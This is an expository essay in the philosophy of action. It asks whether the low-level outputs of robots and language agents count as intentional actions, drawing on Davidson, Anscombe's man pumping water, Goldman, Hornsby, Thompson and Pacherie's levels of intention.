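# Whether the low-level outputs of robots and language agents are intentional actions

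## Background: behaviour, action and acting for a reason

A robot gripper closes around a cup and moves four centimetres upward, and the cup leaves the table. The robot has moved its gripper, lifted the cup and, if the cup was standing on a letter, uncovered the letter. It may have done some of these things for a reason, as a person lifts a cup in order to drink, or the movement may simply have had causes. Philosophers of action, who study the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them, have fairly exact ways of asking such questions about human beings. Engineers now train machines whose outputs look like actions, such as arm movements, moves in a game, clicks on a screen and sentences. Whether those outputs are intentional actions depends partly on what philosophers require of an intentional action and partly on how the machines work.

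### Behaviour and action

Behaviour, in the broad sense, is anything a system does that has a causal explanation, whether or not the system does it for a reason. A thermostat behaves, and so does a sleeper whose leg twitches. An intentional action is something an agent does for a reason. The word "action" on its own has a less definite meaning, somewhere between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* begins with a fire burning a log, where the fire is active in a thin sense. Ants building a nest act in a way the fire does not, and a tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle distinguishes what people do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater, because it exercises reason.

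On one common definition, a piece of behaviour is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. The same behaviour can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Suppose someone wiping a table knocks over a glass. The sweep of the arm was intentional as wiping the table, though not as knocking over the glass, so knocking over the glass was still something the person did. If a magnetic pulse to the brain makes a patient's hand rise, the movement is not intentional under any description, so it is not an action.

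Engineers use the word "action" more loosely. Wong points out in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) that the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines artificial intelligence as the study of agents that receive percepts from their environment and perform actions. Every output counts as an action under this definition, so it doesn't settle whether the gripper acted in the sense that a person does. Wong separates the question of whether a stretch of behaviour is an exercise of a system's agency from the question of whether the system is an agent at all. Philosophers have mostly skipped the second question because nobody doubts that healthy adults are agents, but there is real doubt about robots.

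Agency may also come in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room and switches itself on when dust builds up has a little of several of these, while a speck of dust carried along the same path by a draught has none. This is a sensible way to compare systems, but knowing how much of each capacity a system has does not yet settle whether it made a given movement for a reason. For example, assigning expected values to the available behaviours is close to what some philosophers require for acting on a reason, but a system can be autonomous, in the sense of running without outside control, and have no reasons at all.

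### Reasons why and reasons for which

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why someone acts from the reasons for which they act. If I oversleep and miss a lecture, my oversleeping is a reason why I missed it, but not a reason for which I missed it, since I did not decide to stay away because I had overslept. If I see a doctor because I keep oversleeping, my oversleeping is a reason for which I act. Sandis grants that there are plenty of reasons why robots behave as they do, since their programming gives them dispositions that their surroundings trigger. The question is whether a robot can also act for reasons, in the light of considerations that it takes to favour what it does.

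Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, makes a similar contrast with an engine that fails because of extreme heat. The heat explains the failure but does not count in favour of failing. Suppose instead that Erin leaves a room because the meeting is over. The end of the meeting does count in favour of leaving, and Erin treats it that way. If Erin is wrong and the meeting is still going on, Erin still left for a reason, namely that the meeting was over. But the end of the meeting cannot explain the departure, because it had not happened. The fact that Erin *thought* the meeting was over explains it.

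Mistakes of this kind are useful for thinking about machines. Suppose a life-size photograph of a cup lies on the table and the robot's gripper closes on it. The pattern of light reaching the camera is a reason why the gripper closed. But to say that the robot reached down for the reason that a cup was there, we have to credit it with a state that plays the role of Erin's belief by representing a cup as being there when none is. A causal explanation of how the light led the motor to move does not by itself show that the robot has such a state.

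### Davidson: reasons as causes

The best-known account of acting for a reason comes from a 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which the American philosopher Donald Davidson reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Whoever acts for a reason, on this account, has two things. One is a "pro attitude" toward actions of a certain kind, which covers everything from lifelong principles to passing urges. The other is a belief that the action in question is of that kind. Davidson calls the pair the primary reason and holds that it both justifies the action, at least from the agent's point of view, and causes it. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, puts the requirement in a form close to this:

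If *A* does *x* intentionally, then for some property *F*, *A* has a pro attitude toward actions that are *F*, *A* believes that doing *x* is *F*, and this attitude and belief cause *A* to do *x*.

In Davidson's example, a person flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions, though philosophers dispute how to count actions. Wanting to turn on the light is a reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the prowler, even if the two are the same event. So the belief in the primary reason must be about the action under the description that the reason is supposed to explain.

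Davidson held that a reason explains an action only if it causes it. Many philosophers of the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, thought instead that reasons explain an action by making it intelligible. For example, a driver's raised arm fits a familiar pattern once we learn that the driver was signalling a turn. Davidson agreed that reasons do this, but thought it was not enough, because a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes Gus will provide one, and he also wants a cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would justify the trip. If Larry in fact went for the haircut, justification cannot distinguish that reason from the other, because the soda would justify the trip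 too. According to Davidson, the difference is that the desire for a haircut, with its matching belief, caused Larry to go.

Hieronymi accepts the demand behind this argument, that an explanation must show why the person did act and not just list considerations they could have acted on. But this demand establishes a causal relation only if every explanation of an event is causal. Some of Davidson's opponents instead use counterfactuals to distinguish the reason someone acted on from the other reasons they had. Larry's reason for going was the haircut if he would have gone without the prospect of soda but stayed at home without the prospect of a haircut. These opponents deny that causal relations between mental states and movements make such statements true. Despite this disagreement, either view would lead someone studying a machine to run much the same experiment, removing one candidate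 reason and checking whether the behaviour changes.

The argument applies fairly directly to robots. A robot may have the instruction "lift the cup" in memory and then lift the cup, but the instruction doesn't help explain the movement if the robot would have made the same movement under any instruction. Davidson's conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, as Speaks stresses, because a belief and a desire can cause the movement they justify in an abnormal way, such as through a fit of nerves.

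### Anscombe: the question "Why?" and practical knowledge

In *Intention*, the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe (1957) characterised intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense used to ask for a reason for acting. One can ask why an engine failed, but not in that sense.

The cases in which the question fails to apply give the test its content, and Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* sorts them into three groups. First, the question fails to apply when the agent does not know they are doing the thing in question. If I spray my lawn with grass killer, thinking it is weed killer, and you ask why I am spraying grass killer, I would say I didn't know I was. I am spraying the lawn intentionally but spraying grass killer on it unintentionally. Second, the question fails to apply to involuntary movements, even ones the agent is aware of,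 such as the jerk the body sometimes gives when falling asleep. Third, it fails to apply when the only answer is a cause or a piece of evidence. Someone who supports "I will go for a run" with evidence that they will run is making a prediction, while someone who supports it with a point in favour of running is expressing an intention.

For Anscombe, someone can answer "Why are you doing that?" with "For no particular reason" and still be acting intentionally. The question still applies, just as "How much money is in your pocket?" applies when the answer is "None". Singh concludes that for Anscombe acting intentionally is slightly broader than acting for a reason, though other readers treat the two as coextensive. Davidson held that every intentional action is done for a reason, and read "for no reason" as "for no further reason than wanting to do it". The difference hardly matters for robots,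 since nobody suggests that a robot raises its gripper intentionally but for no particular reason.

The surprised gardener lacks what Anscombe calls practical knowledge, which is an agent's knowledge, not based on observation, of what it is intentionally doing. I can know what I am writing on a blackboard without looking, but I have to look to find out what someone else is writing. Anscombe compares this knowledge to the list of a man who goes shopping while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the detective's record, the record is wrong, but if it doesn't match the man's list, the mistake may lie in what he bought. Practical knowledge is like the shopping list because it sets the standard that the performance has to meet. Anscombe borrows a phrase from Thomas Aquinas and calls such knowledge "the cause of what it understands". This is usually read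 to mean that the agent's grasp of the action helps to make it the action it is. Scholars dispute whether it also means that the knowledge brings about the movement.

Philosophers disagree about whether intentional action always requires knowledge. People say "I didn't realise I was doing that" when they were completely unaware of doing it. This reply defeats the question "Why?", but it may therefore show only that agents must be at least partly aware of their intentional actions. That condition is weaker than knowledge, and a machine could meet it more easily.

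Davidson's and Anscombe's accounts call for different ways of investigating a robot. On Davidson's view, one would look inside it for states that play the parts of belief and desire, and trace what they cause. Anscombe denied that calling an action intentional mentions any extra feature present when it occurs, and she treated motives as interpreting actions rather than producing them. On her view, to settle whether the robot acts intentionally, one would have to ask whether it has a point of view from which the question "Why?" could be answered at all, rather than list its internal states.

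Both standards are modelled on adult humans, and some philosophers think this makes them too demanding as standards for agency in general. Wong mentions the proposal that there are primitive actions, which require neither reasons nor a mind. If so, a robot that fails the tests for acting on reasons could still be an agent in this more basic sense.

### Learned policies and their outputs

A policy π is the function that maps a system's current observation *o* to its next output *a*, so that *a* = π(*o*). Many policies assign a probability to each possible output, and a separate step draws one.

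A policy's low-level output is the smallest unit it emits. For a robot arm, this may be a target angle for each joint, or a small movement of the gripper with a command to open or close it. For a game-playing policy, it is a move on a board or a button press. For a language model, it is a token, which is a word or part of a word, and the model adds each token to the text it uses to compute the next one.

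These units are often smaller than anything people have a name for. Suppose the policy that lifted the cup runs ten times a second and each output shifts the gripper by half a centimetre. The four-centimetre rise then takes eight outputs and just under a second, and "lifting the cup" describes the whole series rather than any single output.

No one wrote those eight outputs down in advance either. An engineer could have done so, with a rule that raises the gripper four centimetres whenever a sensor detects a cup between its fingers. We would then naturally say that the reason for the movement was the engineer's, since the engineer foresaw the situation and chose the response. With a learned policy, engineers choose the form of the function, the examples or rewards to train it on, and a procedure that adjusts its numerical parameters until the outputs match the examples or earn more reward.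 Nobody decides what the gripper should do with this particular cup in this particular light. Chai and Railton note that fixed responses can serve a system well in recurring situations but make it less able to adapt to change. They give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and came up with entirely new moves.

Learning therefore rules out the simple answer that all the reasons belong to the programmer, but it does not show that the machine has reasons of its own. The fact that training rewarded successful lifts is a reason why the gripper rises, in Sandis's sense, just as a line of code would be. People still set most of the goals, but this gives the sceptic little support, because a removal worker who lifts a piano on instructions also lifts it for a reason.

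### Four questions

Taken together, the two standards suggest four questions to ask about any output of a machine.

1. *Is there a hierarchy of true descriptions?* The robot uncovers the letter by lifting the cup, and lifts the cup by raising the gripper. Almost anything with effects passes this test, including a falling branch that floods a cellar by blocking a drain, so a yes here only identifies the descriptions to which the other questions apply.

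2. *Does some state of the system represent the outcome named in a description, and select the output because of it?* This is Davidson's requirement with "belief" and "desire" left out, since it is disputed whether machines have either. (Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" would allow talk of beliefs and desires wherever it predicts behaviour well.) The answer can differ from one description to the next: a policy might represent the cup's being off the table and represent nothing about the letter.

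3. *Does that state produce the output in the right way?* A representation of the raised cup might bring about the rise by accident, as nerves can loosen a person's grip. If it keeps correcting the movement when the cup slips, that is much better evidence that it is guiding what happens.

4. *Can the system know or endorse what it is doing?* This is Anscombe's requirement, loosened to allow for doubts about whether knowledge is strictly necessary. The gripper has no means of answering the question "Why?". A language model will produce an answer whenever someone asks, and the difficulty is to tell whether that answer expresses anything like practical knowledge or is closer to the detective's list, an account put together from the record of what the system has already done.

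## A man pumping water: one movement under many descriptions

In section 23 of *Intention*, Anscombe describes a man moving his arm up and down. His hand is on a pump handle, so he is operating the pump. The pump feeds the tank of a house, so he is replenishing the house's water supply. Someone has poisoned the source, so he is also poisoning the people in the house, who run a murderous government. All these descriptions are true of him at once, and so are many others. His arm casts a shadow on a rockery, muscles in it contract and relax, and the pump clicks in a noticeable rhythm. Anscombe uses the case to ask which of these are descriptions of an intentional action, and how many actions the man is performing.

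### How the answers to "Why?" order the descriptions

Suppose the man knows about the poison and wants the people in the house dead. If someone asks why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is operating the pump. If they ask why he is doing that, he can say that he is replenishing the water supply, and if they ask again, that he is poisoning the inhabitants. The answers give a series of four descriptions:

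- A. He is moving his arm up and down.
- B. He is operating the pump.
- C. He is replenishing the water supply.
- D. He is poisoning the inhabitants.

Each description after the first gives an intention with which the man does what the previous one describes. D is also an intention with which he does A, so he could have answered the first question with "To poison them". The relation doesn't hold in reverse, since he is not poisoning anyone in order to move his arm. Anscombe thinks we can say the man has four intentions or only one, D, to which the others are means.

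Each description also depends on wider circumstances than the one before it. Moving an arm is operating a pump only if the hand is on the handle, and operating the pump is filling the tank only if the pipe is sound. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, compares the descriptions to Russian dolls and points out that the wider circumstances need not be in the future. In a later example of Anscombe's, a person puts ink on paper, and in doing so signs their name, joins a petition and keeps a promise. The person has kept the promise as soon as the signature is on the page.

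The series of descriptions has a limit. In the story, the pumper hopes that once the present rulers are dead, good people will take power and create something like heaven on earth. On Millgram's reading, the man understands how the water will kill the rulers but doesn't really understand how their deaths would lead to utopia, so killing them is part of what he is doing, while bringing about utopia is only something he hopes for. He needs only a modest understanding of how his action serves his end. Someone who knows that their camera is in the basement can't be going upstairs to fetch it, but a person can pump water without a theory of hydraulics.

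Anscombe adds a useful condition for testing such claims. Someone who does P in order that Q can't accept that Q won't happen if they do P. Suppose we convince the man that the pipe to the house has burst. If he goes on pumping and can't explain how else the water will get there, then he was not pumping in order to fill the tank.

### True descriptions that are not intentional

A description of what the man is doing can be true without belonging in the series from A to D. The simplest reason is that he doesn't know it is true, as with the gardener who sprayed grass killer. If the man pumping hasn't noticed his shadow on the rockery, he isn't casting it intentionally.

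A person can also know that a description of his action is true without doing that thing intentionally. If the man notices the clicking but doesn't care about it, he isn't making the pump click for any purpose. If he started to enjoy the rhythm and adjusted his strokes to keep it going, he would be making the pump click intentionally. But this would be a side branch of the series, since he wouldn't be making the pump click in order to fill the tank, or filling the tank in order to make the pump click.

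The poison is a harder case. Anscombe imagines a man who knows the water is poisoned but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. His answer doesn't include poisoning among his aims, so by Anscombe's test he poisoned the household knowingly but not intentionally. Anscombe denies that people can settle what they intend just by announcing it, so a murderer can't escape the charge merely by choosing a convenient description. What else the man does is also evidence of his intention. If he walked past a clean well to get to the poisoned one, he was not just doing his job.

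An action can fit a description the agent was aiming at and still not be intentional under that description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Davidson's example of a man who tries to kill someone by shooting at him. He misses by a mile, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The shot caused the death he wanted, but not in the way he planned, so most people would hesitate to say that he killed the victim intentionally.

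Davidson also has an example that suggests Anscombe's test is too strict. Someone presses hard on a stack of paper to make ten carbon copies at once, without knowing whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, they seem to be making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, discusses a weaker requirement suggested by Kieran Setiya, that anyone who does something intentionally must be doing at least one thing they believe they are doing. The person making copies meets this requirement because they know they are pressing hard. But Speaks notes that the weaker requirement no longer distinguishes which of a person's doings are intentional. Someone who knowingly flips a switch and unknowingly alerts a burglar also meets it.

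### The accordion effect

The philosopher of law Joel Feinberg noticed in 1965 that we can stretch or squeeze our description of what a person did, like an accordion. Bennett (1995), in *An Analysis of the 'by'-locution*, gives an example. A man moved in a certain way with a saw, and so felled a tree, blocked an outlet, diverted a stream, prevented a flood and saved a village. Each of these can answer the question "What did he do?", and we can leave out as many of the intermediate steps as we like.

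The accordion effect also allows us to describe an action by effects that the person never intended. In Davidson's example, flipping a light switch alerts a prowler, so the person who flipped the switch alerted the prowler. The series from A to D therefore includes only some of the descriptions that causal relations make available, and the agent's reasons determine which ones.

Small (2018), in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, describes a person who slams a hand down on a table, sets off a friend's long row of dominoes, and watches them fall with the same horror as the friend. The person counts as having knocked the dominoes down only because of the slam, which they did not merely watch happen. Davidson draws a similar line between moving our bodies, which he thinks is all we ever do, and the effects of those movements, which he thinks are up to nature.

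### One action or many?

Anscombe asks whether the man at the pump is performing four actions or one. She answers that there is one, the moving of his arm, which in these circumstances *is* the operating of the pump, the replenishing of the supply and the poisoning. Davidson agrees. Alvin Goldman argued in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) that there are at least four. Pfeifer defends the one-action view in *Actions and Other Events* (1989) and borrows Irving Thalberg's names for the two camps, "unifiers" and "multipliers".

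Davidson backed up his answer with a general criterion. An event *e* is the same event as *f* if the two share every cause and every effect, and not otherwise. In symbols,

Events *e* and *f* are the same event if and only if they have exactly the same causes and exactly the same effects.

For Goldman, an action is a person's exemplifying an act-property, such as flipping a switch, at a particular time. We can write it as a triple [*x*, *P*, *t*], and two triples represent the same action only if the person, the property and the time are all the same. Flipping a switch and turning on a light are different properties, because people sometimes flip switches when the bulb is dead. So flipping the switch and turning on the light are always two actions.

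The main attraction of the one-action view is economy, since it seems odd that someone could perform dozens of actions just by flipping a switch. The seminar handout *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004) compares different descriptions of an action to "the laptop" and "the computer on my desk", which may refer to one machine. The one-action view also easily explains why flipping the switch and turning on the light are so closely connected, because it treats them as the same action.

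Goldman's best arguments use the principle that if *x* and *y* are identical, then whatever is true of *x* is true of *y*. John pulls a trigger and kills Smith. Pulling the trigger caused the gun to go off, but it sounds wrong to say that killing Smith did. John's piano playing wakes one neighbour and puts another to sleep, but we would not say that putting the second neighbour to sleep woke the first. John says "Hello" loudly because he is tense, but he would have said "Hello" even without the tension.

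Unifiers can reply that some of these sentences are odd but true. "The author of *Hamlet* learned to walk in Stratford" is odd because writing the play had nothing to do with learning to walk, but it is still true. Likewise, if the killing of Smith was a pulling of a trigger, then the killing made the gun go off, though we would rarely have a reason to say so. In the case of the loud greeting, unifiers can say that the tension explains the fact that the greeting was loud and does not cause a second greeting.

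For other examples, the unifier can say that changing the description changes the claim. Suppose John shoots at Smith and misses, and Smith dies of a heart attack from the shock. Smith's weak heart made it possible for John to kill Smith but did not make it possible for John to pull the trigger. Claims about what is possible or necessary are notoriously sensitive to wording. For example, Aristotle taught Alexander the Great, and Aristotle was necessarily Aristotle, but it was not necessary that Alexander's teacher be Aristotle. According to the handout, this reply won't work for every example, since claims about what caused what usually aren't sensitive to wording in this way.

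Timing raises a problem for treating a shooting and a killing as one action. Donald shoots Alvin at noon, and Alvin dies of the wound at midnight. The death comes twelve hours after the shooting, but it sounds false to say that it comes twelve hours after the killing. If that is false, the shooting and the killing differ in a property and can't be identical. Anscombe had already raised this question about the man at the pump when she asked *when* he poisons the household.

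The usual reply is that we can describe an event by its later effects. A woman born in 1900 became a grandmother in 1950. The grandmother's birth took place in 1900, although nobody could have called it that at the time. In the same way, Donald's act at noon was a killing, but nobody could truly have called it one before midnight. I find this more convincing than saying that the killing went on until midnight, when Donald may have been asleep or dead. A multiplier also has to explain why it is wrong to say that Donald shot Alvin and *later* killed him, since Goldman himself holds that when two actions are related in this way, neither comes after the other.

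### Goldman's four kinds of level-generation

If flipping the switch and turning on the light are two actions, we need to explain how they are related. Flipping the switch causes the light to go on, but it does not cause the action of turning on the light. Goldman calls the relation between the two actions "level-generation" and divides it into four kinds.

- *Causal generation.* An action has an effect, and a second action consists in the agent's causing that effect. Flipping the switch generates turning on the light, and closing a door generates keeping out a fly.
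- *Conventional generation.* A rule makes one action count as another. A driver who puts an arm out of the window signals a turn, and a player who moves a chess piece may thereby checkmate an opponent.
- *Simple generation.* The circumstances alone, with no rule and no effect, make one action amount to another. If George has just jumped six feet, then anyone who jumps six feet three inches outjumps George. The circumstances can include the agent's state of mind: dangling a line in the water is fishing if the person hopes to catch fish.
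- *Augmentation generation.* The second description adds a manner or circumstance to the first and entails it. Running a mile at eight miles an hour is an augmented way of running a mile.

Goldman draws the results as trees, with a dot for each action and a line for each link. Causal generation connects moving the arm, operating the pump, replenishing the supply and poisoning the inhabitants. If the pumper had promised his friends to do it, keeping the promise would be on the same tree, joined by a different kind of link. Whistling a tune as he works would get a separate tree. An action can be linked to an intentional one in any of these ways without being intentional itself. For example, a person may intentionally flip a switch and, because the wiring is faulty, set the house on fire unintentionally.

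Pfeifer objects to Goldman's definition of causal generation, under which killing Alvin *consists in* causing Alvin's death. Pulling the trigger also caused Alvin's death, so it is hard to see how the killing differs from pulling the trigger. If Goldman replies that the two are related in some other way, only simple generation seems plausible, and he defined simple generation to exclude causal links.

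### Bennett on "by"

Goldman also argued from the word "by". John turns on the light by flipping the switch, but he doesn't flip the switch by turning on the light, and he doesn't turn on the light by turning on the light. So the relation holds in only one direction, and no act bears it to itself. If flipping the switch and turning on the light were the same act, John couldn't do one by doing the other. Pfeifer replies that "by" may hold in both directions in some cases, and sees no contradiction in saying that a driver signalled by raising an arm and also raised an arm by signalling. But this reply looks weak for switches and lights.

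Bennett has a better answer, that "by" introduces a fact about someone's behaviour rather than relating two actions. In Bennett's analysis, "He broke a promise by coming home late" means that some fact about the man's behaviour conflicted with a promise of his, and that this fact was that he came home late. The words before "by" mean that *some* fact about the person's behaviour has a certain relation to something else, and the words after it identify the fact. "He overcooked the stew by leaving it on the fire too long" works in the same way, with causing in place of conflicting. On this analysis, John turned on the light by flipping the switch, and not the reverse, because the fact that he flipped the switch led to the light's being on. The analysis also makes "by" useless for counting actions, since everyone agrees that the fact that John flipped the switch and the fact that he turned on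 the light are two facts.

Much of the evidence for Bennett's view comes from sentences in which no action follows the word "by". Someone can break a record by not speaking to anyone for five weeks, or fulfil another person's fears by never once thinking of them on a long voyage. The sentence about the voyage is ordinary, even though no particular act of not thinking occurred. Bennett concludes that philosophers should talk about facts instead of acts. If a woman means to slap someone mildly but slaps him hard, saying what she intended and what she did leaves nothing out, so we don't need to debate whether the slap was intentional, or under which description it was.

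I think Bennett is right about "by", except in suggesting that it makes talk of descriptions unnecessary. We still need to know which facts about what he was doing the man at the pump was aiming at. Asking under which descriptions his action was intentional is one way to put that question.

### Basic actions

When someone does one thing by doing another, the chain seems to need a first action that isn't done by doing anything else. The American philosopher Arthur Danto introduced the term "basic action" for this in the 1960s. His example is a person who moves a stone by pushing it. The push causes the stone to move, but the person doesn't move their arm by first doing something else that causes it to move. Danto originally defined an action as basic if no other action of the agent's causes it. This definition has the fault already noted in the switch case, because the push causes the stone's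 motion, not a second action of moving the stone. Most later definitions use "by" instead of "causes".

Goldman begins with basic *types* of action, which a person can typically perform at will without any specific knowledge of how to bring them about. Raising an arm and imagining a green field are basic types. Proving Pythagoras's theorem is not, because one has to know which lines and formulas make up a proof. A particular action is basic if it is an instance of a basic type, is intentional, and is not generated by another intentional action of a basic type. The last condition excludes cases such as raising one's right arm by lifting it with the left. Because the definition uses "intentional", it can't help explain what makes an action intentional.

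In *Actions* (1980), the British philosopher Jennifer Hornsby distinguished two orderings that these definitions conflate. In the causal ordering, contracting the forearm muscles is more basic than clenching the fist, because the contraction causes the fingers to close. The other ordering, which Hornsby calls teleological, follows the agent's planning. Someone who wants to contract those muscles, perhaps because a doctor has asked them to, does it by clenching a fist, so for them clenching the fist is more basic. Something is basic in this sense if the person knows how to do it without relying on knowledge of how to do it by doing something else.

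Philosophers disagree about how large the teleologically basic things a person does can be. Danto and Davidson count only bodily movements as basic. Hornsby, Setiya and others include skilled performances such as tying a shoelace or playing a scale. A beginner at the piano plays C sharp by moving a finger in a certain way, but a practised player just plays C sharp and may no longer know how the finger moves. Setiya calls such finger movements "sub-intentional", since the pianist performs them, but not intentionally. What is basic therefore varies from person to person and changes with practice.

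Small argues that something must be basic in the teleological sense. A Gibson is a Martini with a cocktail onion, but knowing this helps someone make a Gibson only if they also know how to mix a Martini. If they know that only in the form "one mixes a Martini by doing such-and-such", they also need to know how to do such-and-such. Adding more instructions of the same form never gets the drink made. At some point the person must know how to do something and be able to just do it.

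### Thompson and Lavin: the case against basic actions

Michael Thompson, in *Life and Action* (2008), argues that this picture is mistaken. Suppose a person intentionally pushes a stone along a path from α to ω. They must also push it to β, the halfway point. As they set off, it is equally true that they are pushing it to β and that they are pushing it to ω. If a curtain hid the second half of the path, an onlooker could ask why they were pushing it to β, and they could reply, "Because I'm pushing it to ω". So they push the stone to β intentionally and for a reason. But the same argument applies to the point halfway to β, and so on without end. Even raising an arm takes the arm through a halfway position. Every intentional action would then have an earlier part that was itself an intentional action, done for the sake of the whole, and no action would be basic.

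Douglas Lavin develops the argument in *Must There Be Basic Action?* (2012). He thinks philosophers accept basic actions as common sense before they start theorising, and so fail to notice how much depends on them. In particular, the causal theory of action depends on them, because it treats an action as a bodily event with the right mental cause, and so needs bodily events that have no means and ends inside them.

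Setiya replies that the person pushing the stone doesn't care about β. The stone's passing through β is a foreseen consequence of pushing it to ω, like the shadow cast by the pumper's arm. Hornsby, in *Basic Activity*, replies that Thompson mistakes stretches of activity for actions. We could stop a film of a man buttering toast after one second, or two, or two and a half, but he would not have done a different thing intentionally each time. Hornsby adds that if the person had been told to push the stone to δ, a place chosen at random on its path, they would first have had to find out where δ was. They did not need to know that to push the stone to ω, so they surely didn't push it to δ intentionally.

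I think these replies defeat the argument as a proof that there are no basic actions. Small takes no stand on whether they succeed, but shows that the argument covers more than movement. Thompson's reasoning applies to waiting as well as to pushing, since a person who waits for a bus from noon until 12:07 has also waited from noon until 12:02.

Small also thinks that Thompson and Lavin have found a weakness in the usual view of skill, on which planning stops at "tie the shoelace" and automatic processes do the rest. Someone partway through making an omelette counts as making one because they broke the eggs *in order to* make it, and they know what they are doing through the same plan. If tying a shoelace has no such means and ends within it, it is unclear what makes the early finger movements part of tying it, or why the person isn't just watching their own fingers, like the person watching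 the dominoes. Small's solution is that skilled action does contain means and ends, but in a different form from those in a plan made by deliberating. This lets Small keep basic actions without treating skill as mindless.

### When the doer is a machine

Some of these disputes make no difference to how we should study a robot. Suppose the robot uncovers a letter by lifting the cup. Davidson would ask whether this single action is intentional as a lifting of the cup and as an uncovering of the letter. Goldman would count two actions and ask whether each is intentional. We could get evidence on both questions by removing the letter and seeing whether the robot still lifts the cup. Both philosophers would also agree that evidence about the lifting doesn't settle whether the uncovering is intentional, because the robot could intend to lift the cup without intending to uncover the letter.

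The kind of link between descriptions matters more than the number of actions. Causal links don't require a mind, and many conventional links don't seem to either. For example, a program that moves a queen to the right square checkmates its opponent under the rules of chess. It is less clear whether a robot that waves at a visitor greets them. The handout points out that a person who waves to distract someone, or to mock how they wave, may not be greeting them, whatever the local customs are. If greeting requires an intention to greet, describing the robot's arm movement and the customs isn't enough to establish that it greeted the visitor, whether we count one action or two.

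The choice of theory makes a real difference for the low-level outputs. Suppose the robot lifts the cup intentionally. On the one-action view, the whole rise of the gripper is an action under all its true descriptions, including "a series of eight displacements". But the fourth displacement is only *part* of the lift, as breaking an egg is part of making an omelette, so the one-action view does not settle whether it is an action too. If Setiya is right about the pianist's fingers, the fourth displacement could be sub-intentional, and the lack of any reason for it would not count against the robot, since people also make such movements without a reason. If Thompson is right, the robot must meet a much harder standard. It must make the fourth displacement *because* it is lifting the cup, in the sense of "because" that gives a reason.

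Hornsby's reply to Thompson also works less well for this robot than for a person with a stone. The points on the stone's path are arbitrary, but the policy emits eight separate outputs however an observer divides the movement. Hornsby's point about knowledge still applies. The robot might represent the cup as raised without representing any of the heights in between, and we would have to look inside the policy to find out.

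What counts as basic depends on which of Hornsby's orderings we use. The causal ordering applies to any machine, and it usually goes lower than the policy's outputs, down to the currents that drive the motors. The teleological ordering applies only if the system selects means to ends. A policy that maps camera images directly to displacements may not do this. If it doesn't, nothing is basic for it in the teleological sense, and its outputs are "basic actions" only in that they are the smallest units the engineers chose. Even in people, the motor system has its own representations, which may include goals at a lower level than anything the person plans. For a language agent, candidates for the basic action include producing a token, clicking the mouse and making a whole purchase.

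## A person pulling a lever: intentions and motor control

A person is strapped to a spinning wheel that is about to plunge them into freezing water. They can reach a lever on one side and a button on the other. They decide that the lever is more likely to stop the wheel, so they reach for it, grasp it and pull. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, use this example to ask how an intention to pull a lever leads to the right movements. The person forms no intention about the angle of their elbow or when their fingers start to close, though the attempt will fail if these go wrong.

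The descriptions of the man at the pump went upward, from moving his arm to poisoning the household. We can also go downward, from the arm to the muscles and nerves, and ask where the intentional descriptions stop.

### Arms and muscles

People rarely intend to contract particular muscles, and most couldn't name the ones they use. Hornsby's causal and teleological orderings let us say both that the person on the wheel moves their arm by contracting the muscles and that they contract the muscles by moving their arm, as with clenching a fist.

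Davidson accepts that people may make a finger move by contracting muscles, and may even make the muscles contract by making something happen in the brain. He holds that pointing a finger can still be a basic action, despite the objection that the person always does something else that causes it. As with pushing a stone, the contraction causes the finger's motion, not a further action of moving the finger.

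The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm suggested that people make events happen in their brains that are not things they do. Davidson disagrees, arguing that someone who raises an arm intends to do whatever with their body will make the arm go up, and knows they are doing so, and that this includes contracting their muscles. Similarly, people who can't say how their fingers move when they tie a shoelace still know that they are moving them in the way that ties it.

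Davidson admits that descriptions like "whatever it takes to pull the lever" are trivial. They get all their content from the goal, so they apply only to someone who already has that goal. The muscle contraction is intentional under that description, but not under the description "a contraction of the biceps".

Typing shows that people may be aware of few of the details of their own actions. Shepherd (2017), in *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, describes an experiment by Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump with skilled typists, who averaged 68 words a minute. The typists became much slower and less accurate when they had to type only the letters of a four-letter word that one hand normally types. They did not know which hand typed which letters. But skilled typists are sensitive to errors in single keystrokes, so something in them must keep track of the keystrokes while their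 intention concerns the word.

### Three levels of intention

In the 2000s the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie proposed a model with three levels of intention, and *Intentions* (Mylopoulos and Pacherie, 2019) updates it. A *distal intention* sets a goal, such as attending a conference, and prompts reasoning about the means, such as booking travel. It should be consistent with the person's beliefs and other plans. A *proximal intention* ties the plan to the situation the person now perceives, as in "pull that lever now". A *motor intention* specifies the movement in a form the motor system can carry out, and controls it automatically on a very short timescale.

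Some earlier theories held that a distal intention plays no further role once the person starts to act. In Pacherie's model, all three levels of intention remain active during the action. Suppose the person on the wheel has gripped the lever and then notices that it is marked "faster". The motor intention may be guiding the arm well, and the proximal intention may specify the right lever, but the distal intention to get off the wheel alive gives the person grounds to stop, because pulling the lever would no longer serve that goal.

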